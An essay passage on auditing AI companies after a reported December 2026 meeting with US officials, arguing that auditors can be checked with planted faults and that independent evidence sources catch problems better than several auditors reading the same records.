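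According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since met officials, on 3 December 2026, and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety". An auditor could do that without examining an overseer or testing whether the company's own monitoring works. The wording may just be imprecise, in which case the auditors' contracts should make the job clear.

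### Who verifies the verifiers?

Auditors can fail too, and their checkers would need checking in turn. As with the audited tax adviser, the answer is that checkers can catch one another's failures. A regulator could arrange this by giving two audit firms the same records, with known faults planted in them, and comparing what they find. Whoever runs the test must know where the faults are but doesn't need better judgment than the auditors.

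Several imperfect checks can also be more likely to reveal a problem together than any one of them alone. Suppose a hospital's radiologists have stopped reading scans properly, and that planted errors, patients' legal claims and staff reports each have a 50% chance of revealing this within a year. If the three checks are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so there is an 87.5% chance that at least one reveals the problem.

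This calculation holds only if the checks are independent. Three auditors who read the hospital's own log are not independent, because one falsified log can deceive them all, and their combined chance of finding the problem may be barely above 50%. A regulator with money for one more check should therefore seek a new source of evidence, such as following up patients the ward sent home, rather than add another auditor who reads the same files.
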